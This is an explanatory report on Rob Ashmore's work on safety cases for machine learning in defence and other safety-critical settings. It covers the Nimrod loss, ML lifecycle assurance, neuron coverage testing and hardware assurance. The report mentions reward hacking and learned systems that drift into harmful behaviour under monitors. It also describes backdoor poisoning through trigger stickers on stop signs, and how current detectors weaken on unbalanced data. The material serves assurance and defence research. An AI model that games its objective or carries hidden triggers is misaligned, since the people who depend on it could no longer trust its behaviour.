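# Rob Ashmore on Safety Cases for Machine Learning in Defence and Other Safety-Critical Settings

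## Safety cases and the problem machine learning posed, to 2018

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British operators of nuclear sites, offshore platforms and military aircraft have to write them. Rob Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), has worked since the late 2010s on what such an argument needs when the system includes a machine learning (ML) component, whose behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's code. He broadly argues that nobody should trust an ML component in a safety-critical role without organised evidence about its data, training, verification and deployment.

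Ashmore signed *The importance of intent* (2019), a short University of York article on requirements, as a Dstl Fellow and as Programme Fellow of the university's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The University of York (2019) gave him the same title that July, when it announced a survey of ML assurance he had written with two York researchers. His latest paper in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC* is from September 2023 and is about common mode failure, in which one software fault makes several supposedly independent systems fail at once. His York article and conference slides carry a notice that they do not represent the views or policy of the Ministry of Defence.

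### What a safety case contains

The practice spread with a change in British safety law. Before 1974, regulations mostly prescribed specific precautions for each industry, usually after an accident had shown the need. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. Safety cases then became a common way for operators of hazardous plant to show that they had met these goals, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations that required safety cases offshore. Cullen wanted the operator to use its safety case to demonstrate "to itself the safety of its activities" before demonstrating it to a regulator.

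Under Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), contractors must produce a safety case, a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. The case holds only for the specified use and environment. The current issue, published in 2023, keeps the same definition. "Safe" means, roughly, that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

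A safety case for an aircraft's thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, might claim that they will not deploy in flight. The argument would be that the reversers unlock only when the control software declares the aircraft to be on the ground, that the software does so only under certain conditions at the wheels, and that those conditions cannot hold in the air, even with a broken sensor. The evidence might be an analysis of the locking circuit, software test results and a study of sensor failures. Without the argument, a reader could not tell whether these three reports were enough to support the claim. This fault is common in practice, and the Military Aviation Authority complains of safety cases that are "a repository for the Safety evidence with no coherent thread".

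### How conventional software earns confidence

Ashmore used the same reversers in the University of York article to show how engineers turn a requirement into code. "On the ground" is too imprecise to program directly. Designers might fit a weight-on-wheels switch to each main undercarriage leg and have the software report "on ground" when both switches close. Because a switch can break, they also have it report "on ground" when only one switch is closed, if a wheel on that leg is turning above a set speed. But a crosswind can make the aircraft land banked, on one leg, and on a wet runway the wheel on that leg may aquaplane and hardly turn. Engineers write a further condition for each of these circumstances, until the conditions are precise enough to code directly and an engineer can trace every line of the program to the requirement it serves.

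Testing then checks the program against the same requirements. *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) describes how safety engineers do this. In requirements-based testing, they derive test cases from the written requirements, run them and compare the results with the required ones. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure the whole set of tests has exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the decisions that went both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest of the usual measures, counts the conditions inside each decision that have been shown to change its outcome on their own. In the reverser software, a tester could show this for the left-hand switch by holding the right-hand switch closed and both wheels still, opening only the left-hand switch,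 and watching "on ground" change to "not on ground".

If every test passes but some lines never ran, the requirements may have omitted something the software rightly does, the software may contain behaviour that nobody asked for, or the engineers may have written too few tests, and somebody has to find out which. The two measurements are more useful together because passing tests show that the software does what the requirements specify, and full coverage is evidence that it does nothing else. Ashmore and Banks add that code can achieve both and still contain errors.

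The method rests on conditions that neural networks do not meet. People use machine learning for problems they can illustrate with examples but cannot describe exactly, so they have no complete and unambiguous set of requirements. A team can partly break down a task such as "recognise a tumour", but never far enough for anyone to write the code. The link between structure and behaviour is also weak. A conventional program takes different branches for different cases, whereas a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and the result depends on its learned numbers. One test image can therefore run every line of the network's code and leave nearly all of its behaviour unexamined. Researchers, including Ashmore, have since devised coverage measures that count active neurons, but he and Banks concluded that these cannot give the same confidence.

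The Ministry of Defence now accepts that requirements may not be traceable through an ML component, and asks contractors for "alternative arguments" in that case. In 2019 Ashmore suggested keeping the intent of a requirement where the requirement cannot be decomposed. The broken switch, the crosswind and the wet runway still matter when there is no code to trace them to. A developer can ask how the training data represent each of them and how the verification tests address it. The answers may be unsatisfactory, since data on some failures are hard, and in some cases unethical, to collect.

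### The Nimrod and paper safety

An old complaint about arguments built case by case, without a fixed method, is that the people writing them may simply write down what they already believe. The standard example in British defence is the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The fire started when fuel met a hot-air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

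BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, which a training firm reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how many. The fire risk from the duct, Hazard H73, was among them, and the project team later graded it "tolerable". QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave saw a widespread assumption behind these failures that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

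In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated his charge that military safety cases in general were written to show that equipment was safe rather than to find out why it might not be, and so became "self-fulfilling prophesies". He was wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, because the top box already states the conclusion. He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable in the same speech, but rename them "Risk Cases".

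John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at York whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, replied that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not. A stronger reply is to make searching for contrary evidence a duty. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence already required contractors who received data that might refute a safety case to establish the truth and correct any problems. The 2023 issue of the standard extends the duty to development as well, where the contractor's engineering work must be able to detect "counter-evidence", meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. A note in that issue concerns autonomous systems, whose design may lead them to behave in ways their makers did not expect. Somebody has to analyse each unexpected behaviour and decide whether it counts against the case.

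A rule of this kind would have helped the Nimrod's crew only if people had acted on it. The contrary evidence was on file as Hazard H73, and a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. There is also little systematic evidence about how well safety cases work in general. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) ask under what circumstances and to what extent the methods meet the needs they are meant to serve.

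### A fictitious scanner and three kinds of problem

The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, had by then set up a working group on autonomous systems. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) set out the group's approach in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*. They distrusted general talk about autonomy and preferred to reason from an example, even a fictitious and oversimplified one. (This is Andrew Banks, of the consultancy Frazer-Nash; Alec Banks was Ashmore's co-author in 2021.)

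Their system is for medical imaging. A scanner takes a picture of a patient, conventional software prepares it, and a neural network gives one of three outputs. "Re-Image" asks for another scan, "Treatment" starts a course of treatment with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects, and "All-Clear" leads to no further scans or treatment. The network stays fixed after training, so the same image always yields the same diagnosis.

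The example is hard because no output is always safe. Many machines have a safe state to fall back on. A train, for instance, can stop. Here a needless "Re-Image" wastes resources and causes worry if the patient is well, and delays treatment if the patient is ill. Only the correct diagnosis avoids harm. Otherwise the task is about as easy as such tasks get, with one kind of input and three possible outputs. Alexander and colleagues remark that if engineers cannot show this system to be safe, they may have little chance with autonomous cars.

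They then sort the open problems by how close each seems to a solution. One of the closest is checking that the images the system receives in use resemble the data its developers used to train and test it. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and it comes in at least three forms. In covariate shift the inputs change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. In prior probability shift the mix of correct answers changes, perhaps because the disease has become more common. In concept shift the relation between image and correct answer changes, so that an image that once meant "All-Clear" should now mean "Treatment". Techniques exist for detecting each form, but engineers have not agreed on how to apply them well enough for a safety-critical system. Concept shift looks the hardest to detect, because the images may look the same as before. Detecting it requires knowing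 what later happened to patients, and the paper proposes recording how many people fell ill after an "All-Clear".

Solving every problem of this kind would probably still not be enough to deploy "anything of note". Many of the other problems fall into a middle group, for which there are several competing approaches and no clear winner. The main example is how to verify and validate a network trained before deployment. A separate team should test it on separate data, but the paper leaves open what counts as adequate independence. The test data should include difficult cases, such as images corrupted by the scanner or the network connection. Even experts may struggle to give the right diagnosis for these cases.

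Engineers also need a list of typical errors to test for, as they have for conventional software, where they try to provoke known faults such as arithmetic overflow. Alexander and colleagues knew of no generally accepted list for machine learning, even for modern neural networks alone. One entry for such a list is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Including such inputs in the training data gives some protection.

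The last group consists of problems that may have no solution, such as how to assure a system that goes on learning in use. The paper takes its list of failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016). One is reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal definition of good behaviour in a way its designers never wanted. Some of these failures also occur in systems that learn only before release, but testers have a chance to catch them first. A system that learns in service can develop harmful behaviour after the last test. Engineers could add a conventional monitor to restrain it, though a monitor strict enough to guarantee safety may leave the system too little freedom to be useful. The group also includes interactions between different makers' self-driving cars, which might each be safe alone but dangerous in combination, much as simple trading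 programs have together caused sudden market crashes. The working group undertook to tell developers plainly that such problems had no workable solution, so that they would not waste effort.

### Three solutions the paper rejects

The best known proposal for autonomous cars is to let them drive until the record speaks for itself. Alexander and colleagues give no figures for this, so the following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a fleet drives for n hours without a failure, and that failures would occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of so clean a record is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which that probability drops to 5%:

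e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

To show a rate below one in ten million per hour, 3/n has to be below 0.0000001, which takes about 30 million hours. That is some 3,400 years for one car running day and night, or nearly three and a half years for a thousand cars. One failure during that time would raise the total to about 47 million hours.

A rich company could afford that. The paper objects that the evidence has no structure. It supports only the whole car as built, and nobody can divide it up or relate it to particular features of the design, so any change to the system invalidates all of it. With monthly software updates, the count would restart every month, and reaching 30 million hours before the next update would take about 41,000 cars driving nonstop. Most of those hours would also be uneventful, while the safety question is largely about emergencies, which are rare in ordinary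 driving.

"Any change" is a strict condition. A manufacturer might reasonably say that a new radio doesn't affect the braking record, but that is already an argument about the design, with the driving hours as one piece of evidence, and so the beginnings of a safety case. The Nimrod shows what can happen without such an argument. Its 30 years of flying looked like proof of safety, but British Aerospace had added the permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the earlier years gave no evidence about the aircraft with that equipment fitted. Haddon-Cave judged an overflow during refuelling to be the most likely source of the fuel.

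Explanations of single decisions are somewhat more useful. Software that can show which parts of a scan led to "Treatment" helps developers during design and investigators after an accident. But such explanations do not justify confidence in the system, because no human could inspect enough decisions across enough different situations.

The remaining proposal is to license machines as society licenses people, or guide dogs, through training and examinations. A driving test of about half an hour works because the examiner can rely on how humans apply what they have learned to new situations. A learner who stops at a clean stop sign will also stop at one with a sticker on it. Alexander and colleagues cite reports that small paper stickers on road signs could trick a car's visual recognition, and they take adversarial examples in general as evidence that learned models generalise differently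 from people. At a minimum, machines would need radically different examinations from those people sit, and the paper leaves open the possibility that no examination would be enough.

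## Evidence across the machine learning lifecycle, 2019

If no single examination can settle whether a learned component is safe, the evidence has to come from the whole process of building and using it. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), Ashmore and the York researchers mentioned earlier, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson, surveyed more than two decades of research for methods that supply such evidence. They ran no experiments of their own. They argue that the evidence from every stage must be thorough enough to support a compelling assurance case, a structured argument of which a safety case is one kind.

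"Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle" divides the machine learning lifecycle into four stages. For each stage, it defines desiderata, the properties that the stage's product should have, then reviews methods for achieving them and lists the problems that remained unsolved. In total, it lists 14 desiderata and 35 open challenges.

| Stage | Input | Output | Desiderata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Requirements for the model | One data set for training and a separate one for verification | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
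| Model learning | Training data | A trained model and a report on where it performs poorly | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable |
| Model verification | The trained model | A verified model and a verification result | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible |
| Model deployment | The verified model and its evidence | The model at work inside a system | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable |

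When something fails at one stage, the team goes back to an earlier one, usually to get more data. One of the paper's examples is a classifier of British road signs for a self-driving car. Ashmore and his co-authors return to it only occasionally, so most of the stop-sign details below are this report's own illustrations.

### Data management

For the sign classifier, photographs replace a detailed specification. The team collects and preprocesses them (for example, by resizing and labelling), and may augment them with altered copies or synthetic images. It also analyses the resulting dataset for gaps.

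A data set is *relevant* if it matches the behaviour wanted in the place of intended use. Photographs of German signs would not be relevant for a car that will drive in Britain. Data recorded by the finished car would be relevant by definition, but developers can rarely get everything they need that way, so they also reuse existing sets, run trials or use simulations. An attacker may have planted a backdoor in a reused set, meaning doctored examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger, such as a small sticker on a stop sign. Detecting backdoors was an open challenge, so Ashmore and colleagues recommend using trusted sources and protecting the data in transit. Other open challenges were showing that synthetic images represent real roads and not the quirks of a simulator, and dealing with data leakage, where the training data include information the system will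 not have in use. In medical data, for instance, patient ID numbers may differ between people already diagnosed and everyone else.

*Complete* data cover the inputs in suitable combinations. If the animals in a set of photographs always appear against the same backgrounds, a model may learn the backgrounds. The paper defines four spaces that the data might have to cover:

- The input domain, *I*, contains everything the model can accept.
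- The operational domain, *O*, contains what the model may be expected to receive in its intended use.
- The failure domain, *F*, contains what it may receive when another part of the system fails.
- The adversarial domain, *A*, contains what it may receive from an attacker.

A fly on the camera lens belongs in *O* because flies are part of the environment, while a cracked lens belongs in *F* because the camera is broken. The two pictures might look similar, but engineers find flies by studying road conditions and cracked lenses by going through the car's design part by part. The design may also keep some failures from reaching the model, for instance by withholding pictures from a camera that has failed its self-test.

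Ashmore's University of York article on intent gives a way to start filling these spaces. In its aircraft example, the broken switch belongs in *F* and the crosswind in *O*. For a sign classifier, the intent "report every stop sign" should hold in all weather, so the developer has to consider snow on the sign. It should also hold when the car is damaged, for example when a lens is cracked, and when a vandal has put stickers on the sign. The developer then looks for each case in the training data and the tests. It's better to find out before training that the team has no photograph of a snow-covered stop sign.

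Nobody can avoid these judgements by testing everything. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, and with 8 bits each pixel can take 2^8 values. The number of possible images is therefore

(2^8)^65,536 = 2^524,288

which has 157,827 digits. Nearly all of these images would look like static. The road scenes in *O* form a tiny and oddly shaped part of *I*, and nobody can say exactly where its edges are. Developers can plot how each feature varies, compare densely and sparsely sampled regions, and search for large regions with no samples at all. If the car later meets an input from the middle of an empty region, it ought to know that the model has no training data there. But measuring completeness remained an open challenge for both the operational and the adversarial domain. For the failure domain, the difficulty was producing artificial samples that somebody could verify.

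*Balanced* concerns the make-up of the data set itself, regardless of how common each kind of example is in the real world. Suppose a data set contains 990 photographs of speed limit signs and 10 of stop signs. A model that labels every sign a speed limit is 99% accurate, but scoring each class separately shows 100% for speed limits and 0% for stop signs. The team can photograph more stop signs, make varied copies of the ones it has, or discard some speed limits. It can also give stop signs more weight in training, but this can fail in deep networks after many passes through the data. Features can be unbalanced too, for example if nearly all the photographs show daylight. This is easy to detect, but how it affects the model and how to correct it were open challenges in 2019.

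*Accurate* covers errors in measurement and labelling. Some labels have no obvious right answer, such as whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Keeping several labellers consistent was another open challenge, and even a single labeller can be inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Road signs are presumably easier to label, unless they are partly hidden.

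### Model learning

The developers next choose a type of model and train it by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a measure of error. They hold back some of the training data for frequent checks during training, which they call validation. In software engineering, validation means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A safety case that confuses the two meanings greatly overstates what the developers' checks show.

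A *performant* model scores well on quantitative measures that matter in the deployed system. Overall accuracy is a poor choice for the sign classifier, since a missed stop sign may send the car into crossing traffic, while a false detection may only cause needless braking. A receiver operating characteristic curve shows how many more false alarms the team must accept to catch more stop signs, and a cost curve also accounts for how serious each kind of mistake is. Both help developers choose a compromise during training, but the right compromise may differ between an empty lane and a busy junction. Postponing the choice until the car is on the road was an open challenge, as was ensuring that the reported measures are meaningful for the place of use.

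A *robust* model still performs well when its inputs differ from the training data because of the environment or a sensor failure. Developers can train the model on rotated, shifted and relit copies of their photographs. They can also use dropout, which ignores a different random selection of neurons at each training step so that the model can't depend on any one of them. Both methods may improve the overall score, but nobody can tell from that score how much of the remaining error came from fog and how much from glare. Separating these effects was still an unsolved problem in 2019.

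*Reusable* makes sense on the list, even though a model could be safe in one car and useless everywhere else, because training from scratch is expensive and developers often retrain part of an existing network instead. A network that has learned German signs might be a good start for British ones, even though German photographs alone would make a poor data set. Some of the assurance evidence might also carry over if its assumptions hold in the new setting, but faults can carry over too. Ensuring that a reused model had no faults and measuring whether two settings were similar enough were both open challenges.

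An *interpretable* model helps people analyse its outputs. Local methods explain single decisions, but Alexander and colleagues had found that such explanations were not enough to justify confidence in a system. Global methods describe how the whole model behaves. For complex models, Ashmore and colleagues found no global method that gave people useful insight, and no systematic way to build a global explanation from local ones.

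### Model verification

At this stage the desiderata apply to the evidence about the model. *Comprehensive* evidence covers every requirement, every operating condition and every desideratum from the earlier stages. People who did not build the model should devise the test cases independently. According to the paper, this is even more important than in conventional software, because ML development has no traceable breakdown of requirements that might reveal a misunderstanding. Normal testing mostly covers the operational domain, with some failures and attacks, while robustness testing may use anything in the input domain that could cause bad behaviour.

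Formal verification can prove some properties of a model. One method uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of mathematical constraints has a solution. It can show that a model will give the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a particular stop-sign photograph. The weakness is that this distance is measured in pixel values. Light fog may change every pixel a little, while tape changes a few of them a lot, and an engineer can learn little from the proof about which of the two it covers. Most such methods also worked only for neural networks, and extending them to other models was an open challenge.

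Evidence is *contextually relevant* if engineers can relate it to something meaningful in the system's use. For a car, robustness to weather is more informative than robustness to image contrast. The DeepTest tool adds realistic fog or lens distortion to driving images and checks whether the model's answer changes. The altered images need no new labels, since a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. No general framework existed for generating such tests outside driving, and mapping requirements to features of the model was also an open problem.

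Results are *comprehensible* if their aim and limits are clear and they help people find the cause of a failure. One technique varies the test images systematically and tabulates the errors by features such as brightness and surroundings. The table might show that the model misses stop signs in low sun on tree-lined roads, so the team knows what to photograph next. A counterexample from an SMT solver, by contrast, is only an altered image that produces the wrong answer. Turning such a counterexample into a remedy was an open challenge, as was finding a general way to use failed tests to improve training.

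### Model deployment

The survey covers how a verified model fits into a larger system, but leaves out the assurance of the whole system as too large a subject. A model is *fit for purpose* only within a given system. The same classifier might suit a car that shows the driver a reminder but be unsuitable for one that brakes by itself. A model's performance can also change after testing, for example because the car's processor represents numbers less precisely, so some tests have to run on the hardware that the car will use. Engineers must also watch for distribution shift, including shift caused by people changing their behaviour in response to the model. Detecting a shift early enough was an open challenge for complex inputs such as images. Another was deciding what to record, and for how long, so that investigators could explain an accident.

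*Tolerated* means that the surrounding system can cope with an occasional wrong answer. This is necessary because a learned model will rarely be as reliable as conventional components. The car must detect the wrong answer and use another value instead. A monitor might reject a 70 mph limit in a town centre and switch to a value from conventional software, or keep the last good reading. The earlier difficulty with overly strict monitors also applies here. It would help if the model reported its own confidence, but nobody had a suitable measure.

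Several models could also check one another. If two classifiers each miss one stop sign in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same sign only once in 10,000. But if both were trained on photographs without snow, they may miss the same snowy signs, and the joint miss rate could stay close to one in 100. An open challenge was to determine how independent models can be when they are trained on the same data.

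An *adaptable* model is easy to change safely. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson mention weekly or even nightly updates in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, their practical guidance for York. A car could install these while parked, locked and empty. A system that cannot stop could run two copies and update the one on standby. A manufacturer also has to manage the whole fleet, perhaps by trying a new version on a few cars first. The last of the 35 challenges was controlling how much the versions in use should differ. The survey found only two methods that supported updating, possibly because hardly any manufacturers yet had a large fleet of autonomous systems in service.

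### How much evidence is enough

A developer who follows the framework knows what evidence to look for, but not how much is enough. Ashmore and colleagues considered it impossible to set a threshold for test coverage because the benefit of reaching any particular level was unclear, and they doubted whether one threshold could suit every application. Other desiderata had no accepted measure at all. In 2025 Shahbeigi and Hawkins reported that robustness still had no formal definition, and that York's own later methods gave no detailed criteria for judging a safety requirement for an ML component. Requirements are the input to the first stage, so any weakness in them carries through to the later stages.

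If the classifier's true miss rate is p, it will recognise all ten stop signs in a verification set with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. A perfect score on ten signs is therefore compatible with missing one in four. About 300 signs without an error would lower the 95% upper bound on the miss rate to 1%. But this calculation assumes that the signs are independent random draws from the operational domain, and showing that they represent that domain raises the same completeness problem.

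A single threshold may be a mistake, because a sensible one would depend on the use. A missed speed limit, for example, matters less on an empty road than on a busy one. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of ML components situation by situation, notes that industry usually has no complete statistical evidence for a whole system and does not require it. Safety cases use numbers for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest. This is a fair reason to leave the number out of a general survey. Much still depends on the judgement of the people writing the case, which can go badly wrong, as it did with the Nimrod.

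The evidence may also go out of date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes certification based solely on a snapshot before deployment as a poor match for systems that keep changing. It calls for continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from use can strengthen or overturn a claim. The 2019 lifecycle already uses data from operation to train the next model, and a continuous assurance case would also use that data to revise the argument for trusting the current one.

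### The open challenges by 2026

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson revised their survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, for *ACM Computing Surveys*. York's repository lists the refereed version as Paterson, Calinescu and Ashmore (2021), while the computer science bibliography dblp lists it as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2022). The abstract hardly changed, but the reference list includes new work on two of the challenges, covering tools that scan neural networks for backdoors and verification methods for other models such as support vector machines and Bayesian classifiers.

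Backdoor detection has since improved greatly under laboratory conditions. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on the suspect data and extract its internal representation of each image. They rebuild each representation as closely as they can from a mixture of trusted images of the same class, then subtract the result. What remains may be harmless variation, but if many images in one class deviate in the same direction, they probably share a trigger. Across twelve kinds of attack on three standard sets of small images, the method found on average over 99.5% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged under 2% of clean ones. After retraining on the cleaned data, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

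The method assumes that the attacker has a single target class. By default it also uses 30 trusted images per class, but the unbalanced sign set has only ten stop signs. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested the effect of imbalance by poisoning sets of handwritten digits in which one class was more common than most of the others. They labelled the poisoned examples as the common class, which for road signs would mean labelling doctored stop signs as speed limits. With the common class twice as large as each rare one, three earlier detectors found 62%, 88% and 99% of the poisoned samples. At 100 to 1, close to the ratio in the sign example, two of them found about a third, and the other found all of them but also flagged 84% of the clean samples. At 200 to 1, all three found almost none. The attacks also became more effective as the imbalance grew.

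Lin and colleagues propose a detector that adds random noise to each image and measures how much the model's predictions change, since a trigger tends to keep them the same. The detector did much better on unbalanced data, but it too needs a trusted clean sample, and they did not consider attacks with several triggers or targets. A developer who has some trusted data can now check the rest for many known attacks, which was hardly possible in 2019. If none of the data is trusted, the old advice about sources still applies.

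Completeness has been a harder problem, and much of the work has focused on detecting gaps after deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting inputs that a model is not equipped to handle. It also uses the example of a traffic-sign detector, and distinguishes three kinds of gap. A Chinese sign is outside the intended domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. A model may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A car that detects such an input can slow down or hand over to a human, which is useful even though nobody has measured how complete the data were. But Hodge and colleagues warn that it is difficult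 to recognise when a system has left its intended domain in complex surroundings. The third kind of gap may be especially hard to detect, because the sign resembles the training data and a detector that only compares new images with those data would not flag it.

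## Testing, hardware and defence guidance, 2019 to 2026

Ashmore and Banks gave four reasons why test coverage of a neural network does not justify as much confidence as test coverage of conventional software. Three are the differences already described: the requirements are incomplete, nobody can break them down into code, and the link between structure and behaviour is weak. The fourth is that chips designed to run networks fast may give no access to the activity of individual neurons, so a team may be unable to measure coverage on the hardware it will use.

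### Covering neurons in pairs

Ashmore had helped to design one of these measures. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates, and it is far too easy to satisfy. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that 25 random images achieved nearly 100% neuron coverage on a network that reads handwritten digits.

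Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted modified condition/decision coverage instead. Ashmore and two other Dstl researchers were among the six authors, who published a journal paper on the same subject in 2019. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. To cover a pair of neurons, a tester needs two inputs that meet three conditions:

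- The earlier neuron switches on or off between the two inputs.
- No other neuron in its layer switches.
- The later neuron switches too.

Coverage is the proportion of all pairs that are covered. Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a change in value.

The team tested the measures on ten small digit-reading networks, each at least 97% accurate. For each pair of neurons, a program started from an existing image and searched for the closest second image that would produce the required change. If the two images were very similar but the network labelled them differently, they counted as an adversarial example. The ranges below cover all ten networks.

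| Measure | Earlier neuron | Later neuron | Coverage reached | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | Switches | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | Changes value | Switches | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | Switches | Changes value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | Changes value | Changes value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

On a network for small colour photographs, sign-sign coverage exceeded 90%. On VGG16, a much larger image classifier, the team sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on group size. In one example, VGG16 classified a slightly altered traffic light as a "lipstick".

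The search clearly finds adversarial examples, but the coverage measure's contribution is less clear, because the program was already looking for the closest possible image and the percentages do not separate the two effects. The paper's own worked example also shows a gap in the definition of coverage. Between the two inputs, the first neuron in a layer drops from 0.4 to 0 and switches off, and a neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14. The pair counts as covered, as evidence that the first neuron independently affects the later one. But the second neuron in the earlier layer has also risen from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 accounts for the whole −14. Under the paper's rules a neuron at exactly 0 is already on, so this rise isn't a switch. Conventional conditions are either true or false, so they cannot change without switching.

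Sun and colleagues expected their measures to provide evidence of robustness for safety cases. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) considers structural measures more likely than other kinds to enter certification, partly because they resemble the established ones. That resemblance can mislead, because tests can cover every neuron state and still miss a fault. Suppose a single neuron outputs max(0, x − 2), any positive output means "obstacle", and the requirement is to report an obstacle only when x exceeds 3. Tests at x = 1 and x = 4 both pass and cover the neuron's inactive and active states, but they miss the false reports when x is between 2 and 3.

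| x | Output | Reported | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| 4 | 2 | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | Obstacle | No obstacle |

Tests at 1 and 4 both pass and exercise the neuron in both states, so coverage is complete, yet the neuron is wrong at 2.5. The same fault can go undetected in ordinary code. If a programmer types "x > 2" where the requirement is 3, the same two tests pass and cover both branches. But the code has a low-level requirement that gives the threshold, which prompts a tester to try values just either side of 3, and a test at 2.9 would expose the mistake. Testers have no such prompt for a neural network, because nobody writes a requirement for one neuron among millions.

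Ashmore and Banks still found five other uses for coverage measures:

- They can help a team decide whether more training data would be worth collecting.
- They can compare the training and verification sets as the network responds to them, which may differ from how they look to a person.
- They can guide the creation of new inputs that extend the training set in a useful way.
- When two networks perform about equally well, the team can choose the better covered one.
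- In service, a monitor can compare the network's activity with the patterns seen in testing.

The last of these looks the most useful for safety, but it needs access to neuron activity on the working chip, which may not be available. Ashmore and Banks pointed to other methods for the original aims of coverage, such as proofs of robustness and tests spread across the four input spaces of the 2019 survey, but judged that these only partly meet the aims.

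### The program and its chip

Ashmore and Sharp (2022), in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, argue that engineers can only assure a program together with the hardware that runs it, because a program alone is "merely theoretical" and hardware does nothing a user could observe until it has a program. They wanted a set of topics that would apply even to technologies with no standard of their own, and also tried the topics on quantum computers and on computing with chemical reactions.

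A program can fail its user in three ways: the developer misunderstood the requirements, some expected behaviour is missing, or some unexpected behaviour is present. In conventional software, structural coverage guards against unexpected behaviour, on the assumption that behaviour comes mainly from the code's structure and not from data. For a learned program, Ashmore and Sharp rely instead on suitably complete training data, tests on the actual chip, and independent tests with inputs from broken equipment.

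They take a different approach to hardware, because nobody could write down everything a chip does. A chip has to support many programs, and its behaviour depends on physics down to the level of electrons. They therefore start from what the developer expects of the chip and look for ways that expectation could be wrong. Their example is an object-recognition network in an autonomous vehicle, running on a commercial NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, which combines a graphics processor, a conventional processor and two accelerators for neural networks.

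| Hardware topic | What the developer has to consider in the example |
|---|---|
| Initialisation | Whether the chip starts with the right settings, including debug features |
| Interference | Whether settings change in use, or other software on the chip gets in the way |
| Environment | Signals from active sensors on this vehicle and others nearby |
| Integration | Separate processing channels on separate chips |
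| Malicious activity | A hidden circuit that someone has built into the chip |
| Experience | Unfamiliar features, which may lead the program to run on an unexpected part of the chip |
| Documentation | Undocumented features and errors in the manual |
| Development | Differences between the processor used in development and the one used on the road |

In the first four cases the chip is capable of doing what the developer expects but fails to do it at the time, and in the last three it was never capable of it. Malicious activity has a separate row to keep attention on security.

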